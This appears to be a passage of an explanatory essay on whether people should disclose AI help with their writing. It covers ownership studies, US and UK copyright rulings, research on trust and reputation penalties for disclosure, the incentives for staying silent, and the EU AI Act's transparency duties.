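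Several of Draxler and colleagues' participants reasoned this way. One said that nobody marks a document to show that they used Word. Another thought people should credit human ghostwriters because "we don't want to hurt their feelings". That is a good reason to credit Sasha and doesn't apply to GPT-3, but it concerns what the writer owes the helper. A chatbot's lack of feelings has no bearing on whether the reader should know who wrote the text.

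In August 2026, for *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Megan Wei and colleagues asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. They recruited mostly through their own networks and received 64 usable responses, mostly from educated Americans who used AI heavily. The sample is too small to show how common any attitude is, but the responses can help explain it.

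Approving an AI's output did little by itself to make these people feel that the work was theirs. One who had reviewed an AI's output described being "in the loop" but not "in charge". Respondents felt that work was theirs when they had led the process, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten the result. This seems to conflict with the 69% who would claim work as their own after instructing the AI and approving the output. The conflict is smaller if the 69% pictured detailed instructions and several rounds of changes, but the analyst's two lines would also meet Use.AI's condition.

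People don't always feel more ownership when they do more of the work. Without AI, respondents could definitely have done 42% of the tasks that felt like their own, compared with 63% of those that didn't. Two respondents had long wanted to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and they felt strongly that the books AI helped them make were theirs. The tasks that didn't feel like people's own were more often emails, lookups and formatting, which they could have done themselves but didn't care about. Respondents chose their own examples, so some of this difference probably reflects how much the projects mattered to them before they used AI.

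Understanding the work mattered as well. One person who didn't understand much of the code AI had written for them wouldn't call it their work and didn't feel responsible for maintaining it. The analyst might feel the same about a cost model they couldn't explain, but whoever submits work is responsible for it, so the board would still expect an answer.

Some respondents felt that text was theirs because they had trained a model on their own writing. Draxler and colleagues had found that personalisation did not increase people's sense of ownership, but they told all participants that the AI was personalised, including those who received standard text. Their experiment could therefore show only that real personalisation adds little when people already believe the AI is personalised. Participants in both groups had also answered 18 writing prompts and uploaded five of their own texts, so all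 of them had put some work into what they thought was a personalised AI.

Other studies have also found that ownership depends on more than how much a person typed. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, cites earlier research showing that people consider originality, effort and control. Effort made little difference in Fang and colleagues' vignettes on disclosure, so it may affect whether people feel that work is their own but not whether they think they should mention AI.

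Pride and willingness to disclose also did not always go together in the answers that Wei and colleagues collected. Some respondents would disclose their AI use only if they could explain how limited it was, because they expected a bare label to cost them credit for their own part. One lecturer, by contrast, would not tell colleagues about a failed AI experiment because those colleagues were "in love with AI". In both cases the decision depended on the audience. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites research on programmers, whose sense of ownership and willingness to disclose both changed with how independently the AI worked. That is compatible with the August survey, since the AI's independence can affect both attitudes without one causing the other.

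If this is right, persuading people that AI-made work isn't theirs would do little to make them disclose it. Many participants in Draxler and colleagues' study signed postcards that they said should have belonged to the AI.

### What copyright law says

Authorship by direction rests on the claim that directing a machine can make someone an author, and copyright law has had to decide when it does. But people can put their name on a text without holding its copyright, and holding it doesn't settle whether they should mention AI.

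The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains how the agency, which registers American copyrights, applies existing law to work made with AI. People who use AI to assist their own creativity keep their copyright, but purely AI-generated material has none. For work in between, the Office decides case by case whether a human controlled the expression, meaning the actual words or images rather than the idea behind them. It concluded that prompts alone didn't give users enough control with the technology generally available at the time.

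The analyst's two lines contain an idea for a report, and the chatbot supplied the expression. More prompting wouldn't change that. The Office, quoted in the National Law Review, compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law* explains that the Office also considers the time and effort spent on prompts irrelevant, because copyright protects original authorship rather than labour.

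The Office also rejected the argument that a person becomes the author by approving the result. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* compares this "authorship by adoption" to claiming copyright in something one has found. Use.AI's easiest condition combines giving instructions with something very close to this kind of approval, and 69% of respondents accepted it.

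According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the US Copyright Office's test is how much control a human has, not how predictable the result is. Photographers also rely on chance, since they can't control everyone who steps into the frame, but they still carry out the idea and determine most of what the picture shows.

Revising AI text by hand has a different legal effect from prompting, because the reviser chooses the new words. The analyst can have copyright in the new opening paragraph, if it is original enough, but not in the seven or so pages they left alone. A writer who feeds their own story into a chatbot also keeps their rights in any parts that remain recognisable in the output. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025) welcomes the protection for editing but disagrees that editing can be separated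 from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, because an analyst who tells a chatbot to cut a paragraph and move the rent comparison to the top has made the same editorial decisions as one who makes those changes by hand. The distinction is more convincing when the instruction is to "make this clearer", because the chatbot chooses the words.

### The two American lawsuits

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is now over, but it did not test a claim like the analyst's. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. Judge Beryl Howell's *Memorandum Opinion* records that he listed the machine as the author and argued that the copyright should pass to him as the machine's owner. The courts upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, and Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*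 (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case. The requirement of a human author therefore stands, although Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court could still consider it in a later case.

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is much closer to a case of authorship through directing the work. Jason Allen made the image "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and won first place in a digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* says he used more than 600 prompts and compares his argument to the one that won photographers copyright in the nineteenth century, that the camera is a tool and the person directing it is the author.

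According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, Allen's application didn't mention AI, but the Office already knew about the picture because it had won a prize. The Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated, and denied registration when he refused.

Allen would easily satisfy the 69% of Use.AI's respondents who think giving instructions and approving the result is enough. His best argument is that the dice comparison underrates what he did. Rolling again doesn't change the odds, but rewriting a prompt does, and hundreds of revisions might bring a picture close to what someone had imagined. The Office's best reply is that a person can keep revising a picture to match an idea while the machine determines how each brushstroke looks.

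On 16 January 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office asked the court to rule in its favour in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared in July, and no ruling seems to have followed. Even if Allen wins completely, that might not help the analyst, whose two lines show far less control than Allen's 600 prompts.

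### The British exception

British law is more favourable to people who give short instructions. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. For generative AI, that will usually be the person who typed the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*.

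This rule applies only when nobody is an author in the ordinary sense, although it looks like authorship by direction. The Act gives the prompter economic rights but not the right to be identified as the author, which human writers can normally claim. The analyst's side therefore owns the report, but that ownership doesn't establish that the person named on the cover is its author.

Section 9(3) remains in force, but its protection may not last. In March 2026 the UK government said it would prefer to abolish this protection for wholly computer-generated works, while AI-assisted works would keep theirs, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Mondaq notes that the government made no firm commitment to abolish it. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said it would not reform copyright until ministers were confident that reform would meet their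 aims. In October the chair of a parliamentary committee complained in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI.

The table compares the law with Use.AI's three conditions, leaving aside any rights that belong to an employer.

| What the person did | Respondents who claimed the work | United States | United Kingdom |
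|---|---|---|---|
| Gave instructions and approved the result | 69% | No copyright in the AI's text | Usually treated as the author under section 9(3) |
| Revised AI-generated material | 74% | Copyright in original revisions only | Copyright in original revisions; section 9(3) may cover the rest |
| Took responsibility for accuracy | 71% | No effect | No effect |

Accuracy doesn't affect copyright, which protects the way an author expresses something and not the facts in it. Writers keep their rights in an article even if they get everything wrong, and carefully checking its facts doesn't give someone rights in it.

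Many respondents probably meant only that the work felt like theirs or that they deserved the credit, rather than making a legal claim. AI companies' terms may also have led some to believe they had full legal rights. Draxler and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI gave customers all rights in GPT-3's output. A company can give up its own claim to a text, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. OpenAI's terms also required users to publish such texts under their own or their company's name and to state that AI had generated them, so OpenAI evidently saw no conflict between owning a text and disclosing where it came from.

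### Ghostwriters, editors and studio assistants

People put their names on other people's work all the time, and those who defend not disclosing AI use often point this out. One of Draxler and colleagues' participants mentioned the "whole industry of humans" who filled content space before machines did, and 13 of the 96 people in the second study sometimes had others write for them. Whether these familiar customs excuse silence about AI depends largely on what readers already assume, and there is little research on that.

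Few listeners think a president writes every speech alone, and readers of a footballer's memoir can guess that a professional helped. They lose little by not knowing the ghostwriter's name, because they care about the president's commitments and the footballer's memories, and both are real. A ghostwriter normally gets the stories by interviewing the footballer. Readers would rightly feel cheated if a chatbot invented the footballer's childhood from a two-line prompt, or if a human ghostwriter invented it.

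In other settings, ghostwriting is misconduct. A student who buys an essay can't defend it by pointing out that presidents use speechwriters, because the teacher is assessing the student's own ability. Medical journals wrote their authorship rules partly in response to hidden ghostwriters, whose names would have shown readers whose interests were behind an article. Ghostwriting therefore doesn't excuse undisclosed AI-made work in general, and where ghostwriting is acceptable, readers mostly know about it.

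Editing is a better comparison for AI-assisted work. Readers assume that someone at a publishing house corrected a novelist's grammar and questioned a few chapters, and they still consider the novelist the author. A writer who uses a chatbot in the same way has a good case for not mentioning it, unless a rule requires disclosure. Cawley argues that someone who prompts and revises AI-made work is its editor, not its author. An editor who put their own name on the novel would be making a false claim, however good the edits were.

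Artists have long used assistants to paint parts of their pictures, and collectors who buy from a famous studio usually know it. This practice is the comparison that best supports the idea that directing work makes someone its author, because the artist's idea and judgement can matter more than the brushwork. But artists sometimes told buyers about the help. In 1618 Rubens sent the English diplomat Dudley Carleton a list of paintings for sale, noting which he had painted entirely himself and which his pupils had begun. An artist also typically designs the picture and can correct any part of it, while the analyst designed almost nothing.

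These customs don't quite fit an ordinary office, where managers routinely sign reports that junior staff wrote. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* said that using AI "felt like directing a human paralegal". A law firm's clients know that paralegals exist, and may see their hours on the bill, but they also assume that someone competent has read the documents. Similarly, the board may not care who typed the warehouse report, but it expects that someone at the company looked at the rents and thought about the alternatives. If the analyst had checked every figure and could defend the conclusion, the report would meet that expectation and the comparison with a junior's draft would be fairly good, but in the example the analyst only corrected a supplier's name.

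If everyone came to expect that a chatbot had drafted any business email, few readers would be misled if the sender didn't mention it, just as nobody now feels deceived by a printed signature on a circular. Zhu and Molnar's experiments with emails suggest that readers don't expect this yet. A president's audience already knows about speechwriters, but the board reading the warehouse report will probably think that the analyst wrote it.

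## What disclosure costs the person who discloses

If the analyst tells the board that a chatbot wrote most of the warehouse report, the board may trust the report less or think less of the analyst, even though the eight pages haven't changed. This loss of trust, credit or perceived quality is called the disclosure penalty. To measure it, researchers usually show the same work to randomly chosen groups and tell only some of the groups that AI helped make it.

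### Trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments on trust with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment when people disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. A 16% fall would lower a trust rating of 5 out of 7 to 4.2.

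Schilke and Reimann also looked for a way to disclose AI use without losing trust. They tried saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. The SmarterArticles blog post *Confess and Pay* (2026) adds that the penalty remained when a rule required the disclosure, and even when participants already knew about the AI. Those participants learned nothing new about the work from the disclosure, so some of the penalty seems to come from the admission itself, or from the reminder.

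Other researchers have found no loss of trust. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* describes an experiment by Zoe Purcell and colleagues in which strangers played a game for real money. Each player received a message from another player and then decided how much money to send them. An AI label on the message didn't reduce the amount sent or the message sender's trustworthiness rating. The same article cites a review by Lorena Licenji and Julian Hoxha of 47 studies on AI in news. Only ten of those studies isolated the effect of telling readers about AI, and they showed no consistent loss of trust or credibility.

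Perhaps the players didn't mind because a stranger in a money game owes nobody a carefully written message, whereas students expect their professor to read their work. This explanation fits the news studies less well, since readers presumably expect effort from journalists too. Readers may be judging the newspaper more than the reporter, but Schilke and Reimann's investors were also judging an organisation, and they did trust it less. Ober gives figures for only three of the 13 experiments, so 16% to 20% may not be typical even of that project.

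### Readers who already suspect AI

In one experiment, disclosure seemed to raise trust. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed abstracts of research papers to 69 people who knew machine learning. Each abstract came in three versions: the original, the original as edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small language model from Meta), and one that the model had written from the full paper. About half of the participants learned which version they were reading, and the others had to guess. Their average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

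| Version of the abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the researchers | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by the researchers, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Participants trusted the human-written and AI-edited abstracts more when they knew the source, but knowing it made almost no difference for the AI-written ones. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure may matter more for trust than who wrote the text. They include the AI-written abstracts in this because the trust score for those abstracts was significantly above zero with disclosure (0.54) but not without it (0.51). But the two scores differ by only 0.03, which is no evidence that disclosure helped.

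These results are encouraging for people who disclose AI-assisted work. When participants saw all three versions together and knew which was which, 55% preferred the AI-edited one. Those who didn't know had no clear preference, so the label must have made the edited version more attractive. The results are less encouraging for someone like the analyst, whose report was AI-made.

The comparison group probably explains much of the difference from the Arizona results. The participants who had to guess knew that AI might have written the abstract, and in 53 of their 98 guesses they thought it had written or edited it, so disclosure replaced a suspicion with a fact. Zhu and Molnar's email readers didn't suspect AI use unless someone mentioned it, so a person who discloses to readers like them gives up a favourable assumption. The labels in Akpinar and colleagues' study also came from the researchers,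 so participants weren't judging someone who had admitted using AI.

### Laziness, competence and hiring

Workers worry about their reputations as well as about trust. In four experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) compared those worries with how people actually judge AI users (*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*). Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

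In the experiment on workers' expectations, 497 people imagined completing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, easier to replace, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

Reif and colleagues found that these fears were justified. They had another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a coworker or from nobody. The readers rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Needing help can't be the whole reason, since employees helped by a coworker were rated better. The study used 384 different descriptions and found the same pattern whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

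However, the employees in these descriptions hadn't disclosed anything. The researchers told participants about the AI, so the experiment measured the penalty for being known as an AI user. An employee who discloses presumably faces this penalty but may also gain some credit for honesty, which the experiment didn't measure.

Reif and colleagues then tested whether people act on such judgements. They had 1,718 participants play hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers understood that their pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer daily users. Mentioning AI use may therefore help or hurt a job applicant, depending on how often the person reading the application uses it.

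The penalty also depended on the kind of task. A further 1,006 people judged candidates for either manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, and participants thought AI users slightly better suited to them.

Programmers face a penalty for using AI even though their work is already highly digital. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers identical code and varied only the description of how an engineer had made it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, a difference that Reif and colleagues had not found.

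People in the two studies were judging different things. Reif and colleagues' participants were predicting who would do a task well, and a good tool makes good performance more likely. Acar and colleagues' reviewers were inferring an engineer's skill from finished code, and the same tool makes that code weaker evidence of skill. So it could make sense for an engineer to mention AI when applying for a job but not when handing in the work.

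All the judges in Reif and colleagues' experiments were forming a first impression of a stranger. As Reif told Dolan, the effect may be weaker among people who have worked together for years. The analyst's board may already have an opinion of how hard the analyst works.

### Where "ten times lazier" comes from

In its article on Use.AI's July survey, The Next Web said people stay silent partly because colleagues judge workers who disclose AI use "ten times lazier". The figure comes from Atlassian's experiment in the spring of 2026, in which participants judged an invented colleague they knew only from one email summarising a business proposal. Everyone read the same email, but a short note about how the colleague had done the work varied. It either left AI out or disclosed its use, with different amounts of detail and different reasons.

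Atlassian gives the ratio without the percentages behind it. Ratings on a five-point scale can't rise tenfold, so the ratio probably compares the shares of participants who called the colleague lazy. A tenfold increase could be from 1% to 10% or from 6% to 60%, so the ratio doesn't show whether most participants called the colleague lazy.

A clearer result from the experiment is that participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project when the note disclosed AI use. That drop is reason enough not to disclose. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 43% would recommend them, and when it said that AI had helped the team and client, 51% would. If the other disclosures had similar results, roughly 67% to 75% would have recommended the colleague when the note didn't mention AI.

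Atlassian also asked participants about the norms in their own teams. The laziness penalty nearly disappeared among those whose teams celebrated AI, and they rated AI users as more efficient than people who didn't mention AI. The company concludes that the real remedy is to change team culture. But it couldn't assign people to teams at random, and those in AI-friendly teams may have liked AI before they joined. Changing a sceptical team's culture might therefore help less than the comparison suggests.

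In a separate Atlassian poll of 1,006 knowledge workers, nearly 80% said they were entirely open about AI with managers and peers. Yet The Next Web cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which nearly 63% of workers had never told their managers that AI was doing part of their job. The wording may explain some of the difference, because it is easier for people to say that they use AI, as nearly everyone in Atlassian's poll said they did, than to say that it does part of their job.

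The Next Web also cites a June 2026 Harvard Business Review analysis. According to The Next Web, it concluded that employees hide AI use largely because they fear professional consequences, not because they are unaware of disclosure norms. That conclusion is about motives, so it doesn't show how large the penalty is, and The Next Web's one-sentence summary doesn't include the sample or method. Fear is common, with 44% of researchers in the Oxford University Press survey expecting a negative reaction to disclosure. But people also stay quiet because they are confused about the rules or see no need to mention AI.

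### Famous and unknown creators

A strong reputation might protect someone who admits to using AI, or it might give them more to lose. Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested this with a short piece of music, supposedly from an upcoming video game. They told some participants that the Oscar-winning film composer Hans Zimmer had written it and others that a first-year music student had. Half of the participants also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". Carnevale later explained in a podcast interview with the technology site Music Tectonics that Benegal had composed the piece (Nickels, *Should Artists Admit They Use AI?*).

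Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, reports that disclosure hurt the reputations of both composers. Participants assumed that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had, although they had read the same statement about both. This advantage of fame did not offset the damage to his reputation.

The researchers then compared four descriptions of an advertising employee known for creative ideas. In the first, the employee disclosed using AI for creative work, and in the second, only for administrative tasks such as scheduling. In the third, the employee avoided AI, believing that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences. The fourth didn't mention AI.

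Disclosing AI use in creative work harmed an employee's reputation, according to FIU's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026). The harm was smaller, but still present, when the employee used AI only for administrative tasks. Participants were also less inclined to seek out an AI-reliant colleague as a collaborator. An employee who rejected AI did no better than one who said nothing about it.

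That last result may partly reflect the wording. The employee also gave an opinion about where creativity should come from, which could irritate participants who use AI themselves. And someone who already has a strong reputation has little room to improve it. An unknown writer who simply says "I wrote this myself" might gain more, though the experiment included no such writer.

It is also unclear whether audiences lower their opinion of the work or only of the person. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that people rated creative writing less favourably after learning that AI had written all or part of it, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. SmarterArticles reports that they ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Ratings were about 6.2% lower on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the experiments.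 Ratings still fell when the researchers gave the AI a name and a gender and when, in other experiments, they presented the writing as a collaboration.

*Me vs. the machine?* reports a similar result for advice. All participants read advice from ChatGPT, but some believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT found it less effective and less authentic, and were less willing to recommend following it.

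On the other hand, McGuire's *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* reports three experiments and a field survey in which people rated work by a human and an AI about the same as work by two humans, but thought less of a creator whose partner was an AI. The comparison with two humans could explain why ratings of the work didn't fall. If audiences value work less when the credited creator had help of any kind, comparing AI help with human help would hide that loss.

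### Why AI users lose standing

Readers normally take a good report as a sign of the writer's ability and effort, but it is weaker evidence of both if AI could have produced it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, call this attributional ambiguity, because an observer can't tell whether to credit the person or the tool. Ambiguity alone would justify giving AI users less credit for good work, but participants in their study also saw them as lazier than employees who had received no help.

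The assumption that AI users put in less effort can't be the whole cause, because AI also saves effort on personalised emails, and participants didn't rate people lower for using it there. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a perceived lack of legitimacy, meaning that the audience doesn't consider the way the work was done proper for that role. They write in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that people still expect human effort in writing, thinking and innovating. Students may feel that grading is the professor's job, however accurate the AI's marks are. This explanation also fits the loss of trust when a rule requires disclosure, since the rule doesn't change who did the grading.

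Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people judge AI use harshly in social tasks but much less so in practical ones such as organising schedules. Everett attributes this to people thinking you care less about a social task if you use AI for it. A best man who lets a chatbot write his speech may seem to care less about the couple, even if he can prove he could have written a better one himself.

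For creative work, the researchers point to authenticity. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, the AI label had almost no effect on ratings once the researchers controlled for how authentic the writing seemed. Carnevale and colleagues also identified authenticity as the main mechanism. But this kind of analysis can't establish which came first. Readers may decide they dislike AI writing and then call it inauthentic as a result.

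How much each cause matters probably depends on the work. An engineer mainly risks doubts about skill, while the professor and the best man are giving AI a task that others expected them to do themselves. Addressing one doubt may therefore not resolve another. Students who are told that the professor checked the AI's grades may trust their accuracy but still not accept that a professor should grade this way.

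The penalty could fade as AI use becomes ordinary. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that whether someone uses AI reveals less about them as the tools become standard. Disclosure can hardly make an author stand out in a field like computer science, where Mohapatra and Pruthi found that it is already common. Carnevale suggested in the podcast that people who grow up with AI may find its use more acceptable.

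But one study gives a reason to doubt that younger people will be more tolerant. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* reports an experiment in which 1,030 people judged advertisements for invented family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. These effects were stronger among younger participants.

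### Being found out

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when someone else reveals the AI use, which Schilke described to Ober as "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". Exposure probably lowers trust more because people object to the concealment as well as to whatever they already disliked about the AI.

A writer who cares only about reputation can compare the two risks. Let *d* be the cost of disclosing, *e* the cost of exposure and *p* the chance of exposure after staying silent. Disclosing costs *d* for certain, while silence costs *p* × *e* on average. Silence pays while

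*p* × *e* < *d*, or equivalently *p* < *d*/*e*.

If exposure would harm the writer twice as much as disclosure, staying silent does less expected harm until the chance of exposure passes 50%. If exposure would do ten times as much harm, perhaps because the writer would lose a job, that threshold falls to 10%. In a team that welcomes AI, the harm from disclosure, *d*, may be zero or even negative, and then the writer should disclose however small the chance of exposure.

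The chance of exposure is often low. In Akpinar and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to guess were right 36% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. They mistook 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for human work. Detectors are much more accurate, but a colleague reading an email is unlikely to run one. Many freelancers probably overestimate the risk, but they stay silent anyway because they expect being found out to do them little harm.

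The risk of exposure grows with each undisclosed report. If each one has a 5% chance of exposing the writer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one exposure in *n* reports is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes one half at the fourteenth. Suppose a writer needs to disclose only once to a regular client, and would lose twice as much by being exposed as by disclosing. On average, silence then leaves the writer better off for a single report but not for fourteen. A freelancer who has a new client every month would take the loss from disclosing each time, so silence can remain the better option for longer.

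Mistakes can also lead to exposure. In *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*, Boles (2026) reports that The New York Times found misattributed or fabricated quotations in a book about truth in the age of AI. Its author then acknowledged using AI to write it. Someone who checks every quotation is less likely to be caught this way, so careful users have the least reason to disclose under the formula, even though readers would probably mind their AI use least.

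The formula leaves out conscience and the reader's interests. If hiding AI use makes a writer uncomfortable, we can add that discomfort as *m*, and silence is in the writer's interest only while *p* × *e* + *m* < *d*. With *d* at 20, *e* at 40 and *m* at 5, the threshold for *p* falls from 50% to 37.5%. Many people would also tell a client the truth without making any such calculation.

People who never used AI can't avoid suspicion by following the formula. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta had to respond to allegations that AI had generated one of its prize-winning stories. The writer denied the allegations. A participant in Akpinar and colleagues' study blamed AI for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a person had written.

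### Why silence does not become an admission

Economists have an argument for why hiding AI use should stop working. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that when sellers can easily prove how good their products are, buyers come to assume the worst of any seller who stays silent. Sellers of the best products disclose first, which lowers the average quality among those who stay silent. Sellers of the next-best products then have a reason to disclose too, and so on, in a process economists call unravelling.

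Suppose five writers did 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and none of the work on their reports themselves, and each can prove it without losing anything. Readers who know only these possibilities assume a silent writer did the average, 50%, so the writers who did 100% and 75% gain by proving it. The average among the other three is then 25%, so the writer who did 50% gains by disclosing too. That leaves an average of 12.5%, so the writer who did 25% also discloses. Only the writer who did none of the work is still silent, and readers can now infer that from the silence.

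The argument fails if readers can't check what writers tell them. All five can say "I wrote every word", so readers learn nothing from the claim and still give each of them 50% of the credit, including the one who did all the work. An admission of AI use is easier to believe, because few people would falsely confess to something that harms them. Writers can therefore damage their reputations by admitting AI use but can't easily improve them by denying it.

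This could explain why the advertising employee gained nothing by rejecting AI. But participants may have assumed that the employee who said nothing about AI didn't use it for creative work, in which case there was nothing to gain. Zhu and Molnar's results fit the second explanation better, since their readers assumed human authorship unless someone raised the possibility of AI. Unravelling can't begin while readers give full credit to writers who say nothing, even if proof is available.

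Readers may become less trusting. Andrew Deck, a reporter at Nieman Journalism Lab, told Boles that audiences are starting to assume that real media is AI-generated. If that assumption spreads, writers who do their own work will lose credit by staying silent. They will want to prove their authorship, but they will need evidence that readers can check.

Watermarks can supply only part of it. Nielsen Norman Group notes that Anthropic has released a statistical watermark, readable by software but invisible to people, for its newer Claude models. Finding one could expose someone who used AI without saying so, and so raise *p*. A missing watermark proves little, because the writer may have used another company's model.

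Showing the work in progress is more convincing. Carnevale said in the podcast that Benegal expects live demonstrations of the creative process to become much more valuable. A musician can compose in front of an audience, and a novelist can keep dated drafts, though a determined cheat could fake the drafts. But proof takes time, and people will provide it only when the extra credit is worth the trouble. A composer might film a week's work on a soundtrack, but the analyst is unlikely to do the same for an eight-page report.

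## What laws, publishers and employers require

Someone who stays silent about using AI may also be breaking a rule, and if found out, they can lose a job or a publication as well as their reputation. But the law probably allows most of what the 46% in Use.AI's survey would keep quiet about. The new AI laws mostly bind the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that publish what those systems produce. Journals, platforms and employers require more of individual writers than these laws do.

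### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026, three days after Use.AI released its survey. It sets different duties for providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and for deployers, who use those systems for professional purposes. OpenAI is a provider, and a newspaper that uses ChatGPT to draft articles is a deployer.

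Providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. They must also mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate, in a form that software can detect. The marking duty doesn't apply where AI only does standard editing or leaves the meaning of the input largely unchanged. These rules don't require the person using the chatbot to tell anyone they used it.

Deployers must disclose the use of AI in deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose it in AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. In both cases people must be able to notice the disclosure without special software.

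The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a text as published only if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated readers have access to it. This excludes private correspondence, even for work, and documents that stay inside an organisation. For the disclosure duty to apply, the subject must also merit public debate, as politics, public health and consumer safety do. The duty covers an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, but not an AI-generated fantasy novel.

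These guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. When the European Commission (2026) approved the draft on 20 July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

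The Act exempts individuals from the deployer's duties when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The European Commission cites as examples students who have AI write their homework and people who share deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Such students may still be breaking their school's rules. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity, including a freelancer, counts as a professional.

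A deployer is whoever decides to use the AI. Employees who use AI under their company's instructions and control are not deployers, so if a newspaper fails to label an article, the newspaper is responsible, not the reporter. This rule is harder to apply when a reporter hides their use of a chatbot from the editor, because the newspaper never decided to use it.

### The exemption for reviewed text

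Public-interest text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission interprets both conditions strictly. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, including checking its facts. A grammar check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exemption lapses if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The public must also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

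This resembles the view of 71% of Use.AI's respondents that taking responsibility for accuracy is enough to claim authorship. But the exemption requires someone to have checked the facts, and it determines only whether the text needs a label, not who its author is.

The exemption makes sense if labels are meant to protect readers from misinformation, since a competent editor who checks the facts does that too. It does little for readers who want to know who wrote the article. European law lets newspapers omit the label in a case where most people in YouGov's British poll wanted disclosure.

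### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Shortly before Article 50 took effect, the EU amended the Act with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas. The regulation gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported.

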